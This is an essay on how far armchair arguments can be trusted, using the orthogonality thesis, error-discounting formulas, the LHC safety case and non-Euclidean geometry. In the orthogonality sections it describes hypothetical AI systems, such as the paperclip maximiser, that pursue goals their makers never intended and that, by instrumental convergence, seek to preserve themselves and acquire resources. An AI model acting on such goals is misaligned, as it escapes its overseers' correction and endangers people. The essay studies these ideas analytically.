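# How Much Confidence Armchair Arguments About Possible Minds Can Support

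## Possible minds and the orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis is the claim, in the philosophy of artificial intelligence (AI), that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. If the thesis is true, a machine could outthink every human being and care only about the number of paperclips in the world. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the thesis its name and usual wording in *The Superintelligent Will*. His colleague Stuart Armstrong defended a narrower version the following year in *General Purpose Intelligence*. An earlier draft with the same title describes the opposing view as the instinct that a smart enough AI would work out the right morality by itself and everything would be fine.

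Nobody can settle whether the orthogonality thesis is true by examining the goals of a superintelligent machine, so the case for it rests mainly on armchair arguments, which rely on concepts, logic or mathematics rather than new observation or experiment. Most of these arguments start from a picture of all possible minds.

### The space of possible minds

The picture goes back to the British philosopher Aaron Sloman, who published "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds" in 1984. In *The Universe of Minds*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2014) recounts that Sloman wanted researchers to describe what different systems can do, then explain the differences by studying the virtual machines (machines that exist as running software) that could produce them. Sloman opposed sorting the world into things with minds and things without. He also rejected the idea that minds vary along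 a smooth scale, since the space has many gaps and jumps. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan (2018) credits Sloman with the phrase and says the space includes the animals of this planet, extraterrestrial intelligence, forms of intelligence that could have evolved but never did, and every kind of AI that people might build.

In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described the idea as a map, in a passage Yampolskiy quotes. All humans fit in a tiny circle in one corner. A slightly larger circle, still tiny, holds all biological life, and the rest of the map is for minds in general. The map sits inside a still larger space of optimisation processes. Natural selection belongs in that space but outside the map, because it builds complicated machinery without having a mind. Writers in this tradition also use the term "mind design space". *Mind design space*,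 an entry on LessWrong, the discussion site where much of this debate took place, defines it as the configuration space of possible minds.

The map is mainly a warning against relying on intuitions about human minds to judge other kinds. We can safely guess that a human stranger feels anger and sadness, sees and hears, and speaks a language. LessWrong attributes these regularities to the evolutionary pressures on human ancestors, and a mind with another origin need not share them. Bostrom makes the same point with the political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities seem vastly different to us only because we compare them with those of other humans. Under a microscope, their brains would show the same layers of cortex and the same types of neuron.

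The definition of a single point in this space is less clear than Yudkowsky's map suggests. Yampolskiy concedes that no universal definition of a mind exists. He treats each mind as a program, which can be written as a string of binary digits and therefore as a whole number, and argues that there are infinitely many. He starts with a mind whose favourite number is N, copies it, changes the copy's favourite number to N + 1, and repeats this forever. The proof works, but only because his definition treats a mind with a single changed fact as a new mind. Under a stricter definition, all these minds would count as one. So the size of the space depends partly on how minds are counted, and the circles on Yudkowsky's map are not drawn to any measured scale.

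### Bostrom's thesis and Armstrong's narrower one

Bostrom states the orthogonality thesis as "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." He imagines a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, and holds that almost every point corresponds to a logically possible agent.

Bostrom deliberately defines "intelligence" narrowly, as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, whether or not the ends are sensible. He illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way except when they fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still be a superb planner, and the thesis concerns only that kind of skill.

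He also allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long if it could alter itself.

Armstrong takes the exceptions further and writes that the thesis, "taken literally, is false." He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as a wish to be much less efficient. He also excludes goals too unwieldy to use, because an agent that needs five planets' worth of material to write down its goal, or twenty years each time it consults that goal, cannot function as an intelligent being. He replaces the idea of free variation, which suggests changing a single agent's intelligence or goals, with a claim about which agents can exist. Within those limits, his thesis is that "high-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals".

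Armstrong points out that "can exist" is ambiguous. It may mean that such an agent is possible in theory, or that humans could build one if they could build AI at all. He offers direct evidence for the theoretical reading. For agents that people could build, he defends the weaker claim that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's goals, and he says outright that his results do not prove the original thesis for these agents. He made a stronger claim in the draft's abstract, that humans able to build human-level AI could build it "with any goal". In the published abstract, he wrote "an extremely broad spectrum of goals" instead.

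### Three claims under one name

People who say they accept the orthogonality thesis may mean any of three claims. The standard example, the paperclip maximiser, helps to distinguish them. It is an imagined AI whose only final goal is to produce as many paperclips as possible.

**Weak orthogonality** is the claim that for any goal an agent could feasibly pursue, some possible highly intelligent agent pursues it. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on a reference site about mathematics and AI alignment, explains it with a story about aliens who pay a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. Humans would have no special trouble earning the money. They would ask how many paperclips a given plan yields, look for plans that yield many, and remember to grow food in the meantime. If those questions have answers that a paid human can find, an agent could also find them unpaid,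 because paperclips are what it is after. The word "feasibly" does some work here. No payment would help anyone to make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, so Arbital does not count that among the goals the thesis covers. (Armstrong is more generous and thinks an agent could perfectly well *have* an impossible goal, though it would soon discover what it was up against.)

**Strong orthogonality** is the claim that a paperclip maximiser needs no extra complexity and loses no efficiency because of its goal, so the only difficulty it faces is that of making paperclips. This could be false even if the weak claim is true. Suppose a very intelligent agent would stay fixed on paperclips only if it had a blind spot that kept it from noticing how pointless they are, and that this blind spot spoiled its reasoning elsewhere. Paperclip maximisers would then be possible, but a superintelligence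 that made paperclips for pay, with no blind spot, could outthink them all.

The **likelihood claim** is that the AI systems people build in practice will probably have goals their makers did not intend. Unlike the previous two claims, it is about what people will actually build, so its truth depends on training methods, engineers and their aims. Bostrom warns in a footnote that logical possibility is no guide to how easy it would be to give a superintelligence a particular goal. Armstrong observes that a specific team will build the first AIs, with specific methods and aims, and will probably be targeting a narrow range of the possible goals. He concludes that, for such a team, the thesis is mainly a warning that intelligence alone does not guarantee good goals.

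Still, it is easy to slide from the first claim to the third. Bostrom himself remarks that a superintelligence devoted to the decimals of pi is "probably technically easier" to build than one that values human welfare. He may be right, but that is an engineering claim and needs its own support. So does any inference from the number of possible goals to the goals that real systems are likely to have.

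Arguments for AI danger differ in how strong a version of the orthogonality thesis they need. Weak orthogonality is enough to refute the reassurance that a sufficiently intelligent AI *must* turn out good. Arbital infers from the thesis that it is possible to build a nice AI and also possible to botch the attempt, in which case the AI will not become nice on its own. Strictly, these two practical claims require slightly more than weak orthogonality, because human developers must be able to build both the nice design and the botched one, and an agent that exists only as a program too large for any computer is not a threat.

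The worry that an AI with bad goals could compete with rivals that have better ones depends on something close to the strong claim. An argument that catastrophe is *probable* needs the likelihood claim, together with some reason why a goal as harmless-sounding as making paperclips would lead to harm. Bostrom supplies that reason separately in his instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals will often have the same reasons to preserve themselves and acquire resources. Someone could be nearly certain of weak orthogonality and still think the likelihood claim is about as likely to be false as true.

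### Existence claims and universal claims

Weak orthogonality seems easy to defend because it is an existence claim, which says that at least one thing of a kind exists or is possible. A single example proves such a claim. "Some prime number is even" is true because 2 is prime and even. A universal claim is about every thing of a kind, so a single counterexample refutes it. "Every prime number is odd" is false because of 2, even though all the other primes are odd. Claims of impossibility are also universal. The claim that no machine can do a certain thing covers every possible machine, including those nobody has thought of.

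"Some possible superintelligence pursues paperclips" is an existence claim. "Every sufficiently intelligent mind comes to value the welfare of others" is a universal claim, which a single possible paperclip maximiser with no such concern would refute. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* argues that if designing a mind involves at least a billion yes-or-no choices, there are at least 2^1,000,000,000 designs, so a universal claim has that many chances to be false and an existence claim has as many chances to be true. But the number of designs doesn't establish how probable either claim is, because no design can have a self-contradictory property, however many there are.

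Weak orthogonality extends the paperclip case to every feasible goal, with a separate existence claim for each. For every feasible goal G, *there is* a possible agent that is highly intelligent and pursues G. Denying this means claiming that for some feasible goal G, *every* possible highly intelligent agent fails to pursue G. Armstrong argues that anyone who denies the thesis must therefore accept that no efficient algorithm with goal G could exist in the real world, and so that a human society with a million years and huge resources would fail to design one.

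The draft of Armstrong's paper separates two ways of denying the thesis for the superintelligences that humans could design. "Incompleteness" is the claim that none of them could have certain goals. "Convergence" is the claim that all of them would have one of a small set of goals. Incompleteness would be enough to contradict the thesis, but people usually argue about Convergence. The paperclip maximiser, if it is possible, refutes any convergence on benevolence. It does not show that every other goal is possible, and a single impossible goal would refute the thesis in its strictest form. Bostrom and Armstrong both write "more or less any" goal, which leaves room for a few exceptions.

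Producing one example settles an existence claim, but no one can produce a superintelligent paperclip maximiser. Defenders of the thesis therefore have to describe one and argue that the description fits something possible. Even a clear description may fit nothing possible. For example, "the largest prime number" is a clear description, but Euclid proved that no such number exists.

### How sure to be

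An argument of this kind can go wrong without any visible mistake, for example by relying on a hidden assumption, a premise that the conclusion needs but the argument does not state or defend. Bostrom quotes Yudkowsky's example of old science-fiction magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artists took for granted that her attractiveness was a property of the woman, when it depends on who is looking.

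An argument can also go wrong when it moves from a theorem about a formal model to a claim about the world. Armstrong has to make this move because he starts with AIXI, a mathematically defined agent that pursues whatever reward signal it is given but that no computer could run, and ends with agents that could physically exist.

Since such faults are hard to see, it makes sense to give the conclusion a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability from 0 to 1, rather than simply accept or reject it. In the comments under Arbital's article, Yudkowsky stood by a credence of 0.99 in the orthogonality thesis, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought far too high. Calibration is how well a person's credences match how often the claims turn out true. A forecaster who gives 0.9 to each of a hundred claims is well calibrated if about ninety of them come true.

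If an argument about possible minds looks sound, how sure should one be of its conclusion? Nobody can check calibration on a single claim, so the usual remedy is to find a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to give a base rate for the new one. A journal editor, for example, might estimate how likely a new proof is to contain an error from how often earlier submissions did. The choice of class matters, because the error rate among professional mathematicians may be very different from the rate among amateurs attacking famous problems. Arguments about possible minds have no obvious reference class, but they resemble older proofs and arguments about what is possible or impossible in geometry, physics and computing, and we now know which of those held up.

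## The chance that an argument is flawed

When someone relies on an argument for the probability of an event, both the event and the soundness of the argument are uncertain. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows how to combine these uncertainties in one number. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg wanted to know how far to trust experts who call a global catastrophe extremely unlikely, but their formula works for any claim.

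### The formula

Suppose a team of experts studies a possible catastrophe and puts its probability at one in a billion. Strictly, they have estimated how likely the catastrophe is *if their argument is sound*. Among a billion arguments that look watertight, some will surely have hidden flaws. Let X stand for the catastrophe and A for the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

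where P(X | A) means the probability of X given that A is true. The experts supply only P(X | A), and their readers have to estimate the rest.

Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The second half of the formula is then one in a million, and the first half adds only about one in a billion. The total is just over one in a million, roughly a thousand times the experts' figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the argument was probably flawed.

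The same formula applies to claims of impossibility. For an argument that X cannot happen, P(X | A) is zero, so the first term disappears and the second is unchanged.

P(X | not A) is usually the hardest number to estimate. It is the credence a person would have in X after learning that this argument had failed, given everything else they know. It can be well above zero, since people often give bad arguments for true conclusions.

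Ord and colleagues were interested in very low probabilities, but they note that the effect is symmetric, so doubt about an argument also lowers a very high estimate. For example, an argument might justify a credence of 0.99 if it were sound, and have a 0.9 chance of being sound. If the conclusion would deserve a credence of 0.6 without the argument, the formula gives (0.99 × 0.9) + (0.6 × 0.1) = 0.951, so the credence should be about 0.95. This raises the chance of being wrong from one in a hundred to about one in twenty.

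The table keeps P(X | A) at 0.99 and varies the other two numbers.

| P(X \| not A) | P(A) = 0.99 | P(A) = 0.9 | P(A) = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.980 | 0.891 | 0.495 |
| 0.3 | 0.983 | 0.921 | 0.645 |
| 0.6 | 0.986 | 0.951 | 0.795 |
| 0.9 | 0.989 | 0.981 | 0.945 |

If the argument is almost certainly sound, P(X | not A) hardly matters. If it has an even chance of being sound, P(X | not A) can move the final credence in X from about 0.5 to nearly 0.95. In the middle column, where the chance of soundness is 0.9, someone can finish at 0.99 only if their credence would be 0.99 without the argument, in which case the argument was not needed. Even a purported proof, with P(X | A) equal to 1 and the same 0.9 chance of being sound, gets someone to 0.99 only if their credence would have been 0.9 anyway.

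### Inside and outside an argument

Scott Alexander's *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* reaches the same result with an election forecast. A statistical model gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning, and you have no other information. That figure is the confidence inside the argument. Your confidence from outside it should be much lower, because programmers write bugs and website staff swap the candidates' numbers far more often than once in a billion.

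Alexander argues that the more you distrust the model, the further you should move back towards 50-50, because the model was the only thing that moved you away from it. This is his answer to the objection that a broken model is as likely to be too low as too high, so the errors should cancel. In the formula, P(X | not A) is about a half here.

An extreme probability can be sensible if it doesn't depend on a long argument. If all you know about a lottery is that it has a billion tickets and Bob holds one, you would start by giving him a one-in-a-billion chance of winning. The draw may be rigged, but you have no reason to think that someone rigged it for Bob.

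The worst example Alexander gives is a creationist calculation that puts the odds in favour of a divine creator at 10^4,478,296 to one. He grants that the arithmetic is probably right. But it gives the chance that the parts of a cell would come together completely at random under one particular set of assumptions, and the creationist mistook this for the chance that life could arise without God. Allowing for the possibility that the calculation didn't apply would have made the odds far lower.

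### Theory, model and calculation

"Is the argument sound?" is a hard question to put a number on, so Ord and colleagues break it into three. Someone estimating whether an asteroid will hit the Earth needs a *theory* of gravity, Newton's or Einstein's. They need a *model*, which applies the theory to this asteroid, with its position, speed and mass, and settles which other bodies to include. Then they do the *calculation*. If T and M mean that the theory and the model are adequate, and C that the calculation is correct, then

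P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C).

If an argument has three parts, each with a 0.97 chance of being right, the chance that the whole argument is right is only about 0.91. The theory behind an argument needs to be *adequate* rather than true, because a false theory can still be good enough. Newtonian mechanics is strictly false but works for many purposes, though not for the orbits of electrons.

Each part of an argument has failed in serious work. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars probe because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. For nine years, a standard search routine in the Java programming language had a bug that appeared only with very long lists. Both count as calculation errors. Hospital staff get 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, even with lives at stake. From this, Ord and colleagues suggest that one mistake per thousand simple calculations is a reasonable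 guess for risk analysts.

In 1954, a flawed model led the Los Alamos designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test to expect a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers understood the relevant physics, but their model left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the energy.

The best example of an error in theory is Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. He calculated it from the planet's temperature and the way rock conducts heat, without allowing for heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had discovered yet. Leaving out radioactivity today would be a modelling error, but Kelvin was relying on a hidden assumption that no amount of care with the physics known at the time would have exposed.

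The split between calculation, model and theory carries over fairly well to armchair arguments. The calculation corresponds to the chain of deductions, the model to the formal picture of the thing under discussion, and the theory to the background concepts. A computer that checks every line of a proof pushes P(C) close to 1 but does not raise the other two factors. The step from the formal picture to the world is still open to doubt.

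### The Large Hadron Collider

Ord and colleagues tested their method on particle colliders, which smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Critics feared that a collision might produce a black hole, or a clump of "strange matter" that would convert the whole planet into strange matter. The standard reassurance is that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years, many of them far more energetic, without destroying the Moon or the stars.

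A 1999 analysis used a version of this argument to put the risk from strange matter at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider below two in a billion per year of operation. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times the bound it gave.

The collider had been running for five years on this safety argument when, in 2005, the physicist Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in it. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be around to observe a planet that had been destroyed. Their corrected analysis gave an even lower risk, under one in a trillion per year.

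The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider, at the CERN laboratory, changed more often. Johnson (2017) recounts the changes in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that, under certain assumptions, this one could. A CERN group replied in 2003 that any such black hole would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, a predicted effect that no experiment has confirmed. The next year a pioneer of that theory questioned it, and CERN commissioned more work.

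The result was a 2008 paper by the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, which Ord and colleagues admire for its structure. It makes three arguments, each of which matters only if the previous one fails. First, several theories imply that small black holes decay quickly. Second, if they don't decay, they probably can't shed their electric charge either, and in that case cosmic rays would already have revealed any danger. Third, if they are both stable and neutral, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

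Ord and colleagues were still not satisfied. If society would tolerate an expected loss of 1,000 lives from the experiment (a figure they chose for illustration), then with 6.5 billion people on Earth, the product P(X | not A) × P(not A) must be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if we generously assume that the safety case has only a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They saw no basis for a figure that low without a further argument.

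Mangano once mentioned a probability below 10^-40 in a talk, a good example of a number calculated within an argument. By Johnson's account, it was the chance that one particular white dwarf star would have survived *if* the laws of physics allowed the collider to make dangerous black holes. Concluding from this that the Earth is safe takes several more assumptions. The courts did not examine the matter either, because, as *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) found, problems of jurisdiction had kept every lawsuit from reaching a ruling on the merits.

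The collider has run for years without incident, so the physicists' conclusion was right even though their arguments were abandoned. P(X | not A) therefore needs its own estimate.

### How often published arguments fail

To estimate P(not A), Ord and colleagues used the rate at which journals retract, or formally withdraw, papers. They took their figures from *How many scientific papers should be retracted?* (Cokol, Iossifov and colleagues, 2007). The raw rate in a large biomedical database was 6.3 per 100,000 papers. The estimated rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal got as much scrutiny as the most prestigious ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, since journals retract a paper only when the flaw is grave and someone notices it.

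More recent counts are higher. Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries*, found that journals had retracted 0.12% of papers published in 2021, and that the rate had doubled about every 5.6 years since 1992. Zhou, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence and Trends in Global Retractions Explored Through a Topic Lens*, found a rate of about 0.41% for papers from 2022 and named systematic fraud as the main cause. In their data, the rate for physics is a tenth of the rate for electrical engineering and computer science.

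These figures aren't rates of bad reasoning because they include misconduct, which is hardly a concern with armchair arguments, since they have no data to fake. Ord and colleagues cite a study in which 62% of retractions came from honest error. Fang, Steen and Casadevall (2012), in *Misconduct accounts for the majority of retracted scientific publications*, reviewed 2,047 retracted papers, checking the journals' notices against outside investigations, and attributed 21.3% to error and 67.4% to misconduct. If the 21.3% share applies to the adjusted range of 0.1% to 1%, honest mistakes account for only about 0.02% to 0.2% of papers.

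The results are very different when papers are checked directly for errors. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran an AI checker on 2,500 papers from three leading AI venues. It flagged at least one potentially substantive mistake in 24 to 36% of them, depending on the venue. People reviewed 316 of the mistakes it flagged, both major and minor, and confirmed 263. The checker also caught 60% of the errors that the researchers had planted in other papers. More than half of all the mistakes it flagged were mathematical. However, the "potentially substantive" category is broad. It includes an invalid step in the proof of a theorem, but also a dataset described as a hundred times its true size, which may not affect the paper's conclusion.

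P(not A) could be one in a thousand or one in four, depending on the field and on what counts as a flaw. None of these samples closely resembles philosophical argument, and some published mathematical proofs contain errors too. Still, the figures make it hard to defend a P(not A) of one in a million for any single argument that nobody can test.

### Whether the correction ever ends

Any correction for possible error rests on an argument that may also be wrong, which seems to call for a second correction, then a third, and so on. Ord and colleagues accept that no argument can fully allow for its own failure, but they use their own paper to show that doubt about a correction shrinks it without removing it. Suppose there is a 90% chance that their method is mistaken and that readers should take experts' figures at face value. If experts put a risk at one in a billion and the method puts it at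 one in a million, the combined estimate is still about one in ten million, because the 10% chance that the method is right accounts for nearly all of the total.

A second argument for the same conclusion can reduce the original doubt. Two arguments are independent if learning that one is flawed leaves the chance of a flaw in the other unchanged. If the earlier argument and a second one each have a 0.9 chance of being sound, and they are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The overall credence then rises from 0.951 to 0.986, assuming that one sound argument is enough to justify a credence of 0.99. If a flaw in the first would raise the chance of a flaw in the second to 0.5, the chance that both are flawed is 0.05 and the credence is about 0.97. If both are sound exactly when the same premise is true, the second adds nothing.

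So counting arguments is not enough, because two proofs that begin from the same definition of intelligence share any flaw in that definition. People can also be a common source of error. According to Johnson, all five members of the group that assessed the collider's safety came from CERN's own theory division, and one CERN theorist who worked on a safety report later called such reviews a "foregone conclusion".

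*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) measures how often AI reviewers miss the same errors. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to a range of AI reviewers. The best caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, so using more than one reviewer helped. But if the eleven systems in the main comparison had missed errors independently, the chance of any given error escaping all of them would have been about one in 6,500, and the expected number of escapes would have been close to zero. Instead, seven escaped, all of them omissions, where Litvak had deleted something the paper needed. A hidden assumption is also an omission, so a dozen readers who find no false statement in an argument may all have missed the same absent premise.

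### Whether it licenses doubt about everything

The other common objection is that the formula has absurd consequences. If no argument is certain, nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the risks cancel. More generally, the formula moves a credence towards P(X | not A), which depends on the remaining evidence. Someone who finds a mistake in one proof that there are infinitely many primes can still be confident of the result, because there are other proofs.

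Alexander takes a more radical position in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, a blog post he republished in 2019. If someone has a good argument that the Early Bronze Age worked completely differently from what historians believe, he would rather not hear it. He reasons that when false arguments in a field sound just as convincing as true ones, being convinced is no evidence at all. That is correct under that condition, but a specialist who can tell good arguments about the Bronze Age from bad ones does learn something by being convinced.

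*The failure of counter-arguments argument*, a LessWrong post, argues that if a successful critique would have lowered your belief in AI risk, the failure of the critiques has to raise it. The post attributes 30% of the case's strength to the argument itself and 70% to the weakness of the replies. The principle is sound, but the size of the effect depends on how likely the critics were to find a flaw if there was one. Suppose an argument has a 10% chance of being flawed. If critics would have found the flaw half the time, their failure lowers that chance to about 5%. If they would have found it one time in twenty, the chance falls only to about 9.5%. The post concedes that the most prominent AI researchers had not yet made a serious attempt to refute the argument.

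A record of strange arguments that nobody could refute at the time would help estimate how often such arguments are flawed, and people debating AI risk online have tried to compile one. They listed heliocentrism, germ theory and plate tectonics among the ideas that once sounded ridiculous and proved right, and phlogiston and cold fusion among those that proved wrong. They did not arrive at an error rate. One of them pointed out that it is hard to recognise failed arguments that once had no rebuttal, because they now have good counterarguments. The most useful entry was Bertrand Russell's Cold War argument that humanity faced extinction, a return to barbarism or a single world government. Nobody in the discussion could find a good rebuttal from the period. The argument failed because Russell's list of possible futures was incomplete.

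## Euclidean geometry and what can be conceived

For about two thousand years, Euclid's geometry was the standard example of certain knowledge reached by armchair argument. Around 1800, most educated people took it to describe the only space there is, and many thought no other geometry could make sense. The second belief, a universal claim about possible spaces, was false. Its history is documented well enough to show how careful people came to hold it and where their reasoning failed.

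### The parallel postulate

Euclid derived his theorems from a short list of postulates. Most are simple, such as the one that allows a straight line between any two points. The fifth, the parallel postulate, is more complicated. If a straight line crosses two others, and the interior angles on one side add up to less than two right angles, then the two lines will meet on that side if they go on far enough. An equivalent version, which is easier to picture, is that through a point not on a given line, there is exactly one line in the same plane that never meets it.

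Nobody can check Euclid's parallel postulate by drawing, because the lines it describes may meet only very far away. Greek, Islamic and European geometers therefore tried to derive it from the other postulates. They all failed, often because they relied on a hidden assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Geometry* gives the example of John Wallis, who argued in 1665 from the premise that any triangle has copies of every size. That premise is equivalent to the postulate, though it sounds harmless. In 1763 G. S. Klügel reviewed many attempted proofs and found that their premises were no clearer or more secure than the postulate itself.

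These failures did little to weaken belief in the postulate. John Locke had written in 1690 that we cannot conceive of the angles of a triangle adding up to anything but two right angles. In 1796 the astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace called the attempted proofs futile and added that "no one can doubt this postulate".

The Italian Jesuit Gerolamo Saccheri came close to the alternative. In a book published in 1733, he set out to prove the postulate and to reform the theory of proportions, according to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *Euclid Vindicated from Every Blemish* (2014). He assumed that the postulate is false and looked for a contradiction. He drew a base, put up two equal sides at right angles to it, and joined their tops with a straight line. The two top angles must be equal, so they are both right, both obtuse or both acute. Omar Khayyam and Nasir al-Din al-Tusi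 had studied the same three cases centuries earlier.

If the angles are right, Euclid's postulate follows. If they are obtuse, straight lines have a finite length, and Saccheri correctly rejected this case because it breaks another of Euclid's postulates. In the acute case he proved many strange theorems, such as that some straight lines approach each other forever without meeting, but he found no contradiction. He mistook this strangeness for a contradiction and declared the case false because it was "repugnant to the nature of the straight line". His theorems are now ordinary results of hyperbolic geometry.

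### Kant on space

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant tried to explain how geometry could be so certain. He thought its truths were *synthetic*, meaning that they do not follow from definitions alone. Analysing the concepts of a line and a triangle, for example, would not show that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. He also thought these truths were *a priori*, meaning that we know them independently of experience. From experience, he argued, we could learn only that no exception had turned up so far, whereas the truths of geometry are necessary.

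Kant explained this by arguing that space is the form in which human minds perceive things as outside themselves. Geometry, he thought, describes that form, so it holds for anything we could perceive that way.

Cuffaro observes in *Kant's Views on Non-Euclidean Geometry* (2012) that Kant never mentions Euclid by name in these discussions, but no other geometry was in general use at the time. One of Kant's examples depends on the parallel postulate. To find the sum of a triangle's angles, his geometer extends one side and draws a line parallel to another. The geometer then sees that the three angles fit together along a straight line, which they do only if parallel lines behave as Euclid assumed.

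Kant limited his claim, though. He wrote that we can speak of space "solely from the human standpoint" and that we cannot judge whether other thinking beings perceive under the same conditions. He also granted that the *concept* of a figure enclosed by two straight lines contains no contradiction. He thought such a figure was impossible because nobody can construct it in space.

### Geometry without the postulate

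In 1818 the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss privately accepted an account of a non-Euclidean geometry from F. K. Schweikart, a professor of law, and he later told a colleague that Euclid's geometry was not as certain as arithmetic. János Bolyai in Hungary and Nikolai Lobachevsky in Russia independently published the first full accounts of such a geometry in the 1830s. They assumed that many lines through a point do not meet a given line, and derived formulas for triangles that closely resemble those for triangles on a sphere.

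The sphere is the easier case to calculate. The shortest route between two points on it runs along a great circle, such as the equator or a meridian, so great circles take the place of straight lines. Start at the North Pole, go down a meridian to the equator, travel a quarter of the way round the equator, and return to the Pole. All three corners are right angles, so the angles add up to 270° instead of 180°. For a triangle of area A on a sphere of radius R, with angles in radians (π radians make 180°),

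angle sum − π = A / R²

This triangle covers an eighth of the sphere, so A = 4πR²/8 = πR²/2. The excess is π/2, or 90°, as it should be. A triangular field of one square kilometre on the Earth has an excess of about 0.005 seconds of arc, or roughly a millionth of a degree.

In Bolyai and Lobachevsky's geometry, the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180°. The shortfall is A / k², where A is the triangle's area and k is a fixed length. If k is enormous, every triangle anyone has ever drawn will look Euclidean, so everyday experience could never have settled whether space is Euclidean. The formula also shows what was wrong with Wallis's proof. A larger copy of a triangle would have a larger area and therefore a larger shortfall, so its angles could not all be the same. Copies of every size exist only if the shortfall is always zero, as in Euclid's geometry.

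Bolyai and Lobachevsky had found no contradiction in their geometry, but a later theorem might still have revealed one. Very few people accepted it before the 1860s. In 1868 Eugenio Beltrami gave people a much better reason to accept it by building a model of it within Euclidean geometry.

In Beltrami's model, the plane is the inside of a circular disc and each chord is a "line". Through a point that is not on a given chord, we can draw many chords that do not cross it, so the parallel postulate fails. The chords have finite length by ordinary measurement, but Beltrami used a measure of distance that grows without limit towards the edge. In a disc of radius 1, a point at an ordinary distance r from the centre is ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) from it on this measure, which gives 0.55 for a point halfway to the edge, 1.47 for a point nine-tenths of the way and 3.80 at 0.999. The edge is infinitely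 far away, so every line is infinitely long, and Euclid's other postulates hold.

In Beltrami's model, every statement in the new geometry corresponds to a statement about chords in an ordinary disc. Any contradiction in the new geometry would therefore also be a contradiction in Euclid's, so nobody can derive the parallel postulate from the others unless Euclid's geometry is inconsistent. "There is a consistent geometry in which the postulate fails" is an existence claim, and Beltrami supported it with an example that did not depend on anyone's ability to picture the new plane as a surface. In fact, David Hilbert proved in 1901 that no surface in ordinary space has exactly this geometry.

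A consistent geometry might still describe nothing real. Lobachevsky tried to test his against astronomical observations, without a clear result. In a lecture published in 1868, Bernhard Riemann allowed for spaces whose curvature varies from point to point. Albert Einstein used this mathematics in his general theory of relativity, in which matter curves spacetime, so physicists have to measure a region to find its geometry.

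Henri Poincaré argued in 1898 that no measurement could decide whether space is Euclidean. If the angles of a huge triangle of light rays added up to less than 180°, we could say either that space is not Euclidean or that it is Euclidean and the light travels along curves. Federigo Enriques replied in 1906 that we can vary or allow for real distorting influences, such as heat. If no change of circumstances ever altered the result, it would be reasonable to conclude that light follows the straightest available paths and that space is not Euclidean.

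By the middle of the twentieth century, the usual view, which Cuffaro quotes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, was that mathematical geometry is a priori but does not describe physical space, whereas physical geometry describes space but rests on experience. The old certainty had come from failing to separate the two. Euclid's theorems still follow from his postulates, despite Beltrami's disc and Einstein's theory. The assumption that those postulates describe the space we live in turned out to be wrong, and few people before Gauss had noticed they were making it.

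### What a Kantian can keep

The consistency of non-Euclidean geometry does not by itself refute Kant, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. His claim was about what we can intuit (roughly, what we can present to ourselves in space), and he had already allowed that non-Euclidean figures involve no contradiction. Suber, in *Geometry and Arithmetic are Synthetic*, thinks non-Euclidean geometry supports Kant's view that geometry is synthetic. If the parallel postulate were true by definition, denying it would be a contradiction, and Beltrami's model shows that it isn't. But this argument defends only that view. The certainty came from Kant's other claim, that we know the geometry of space before experience.

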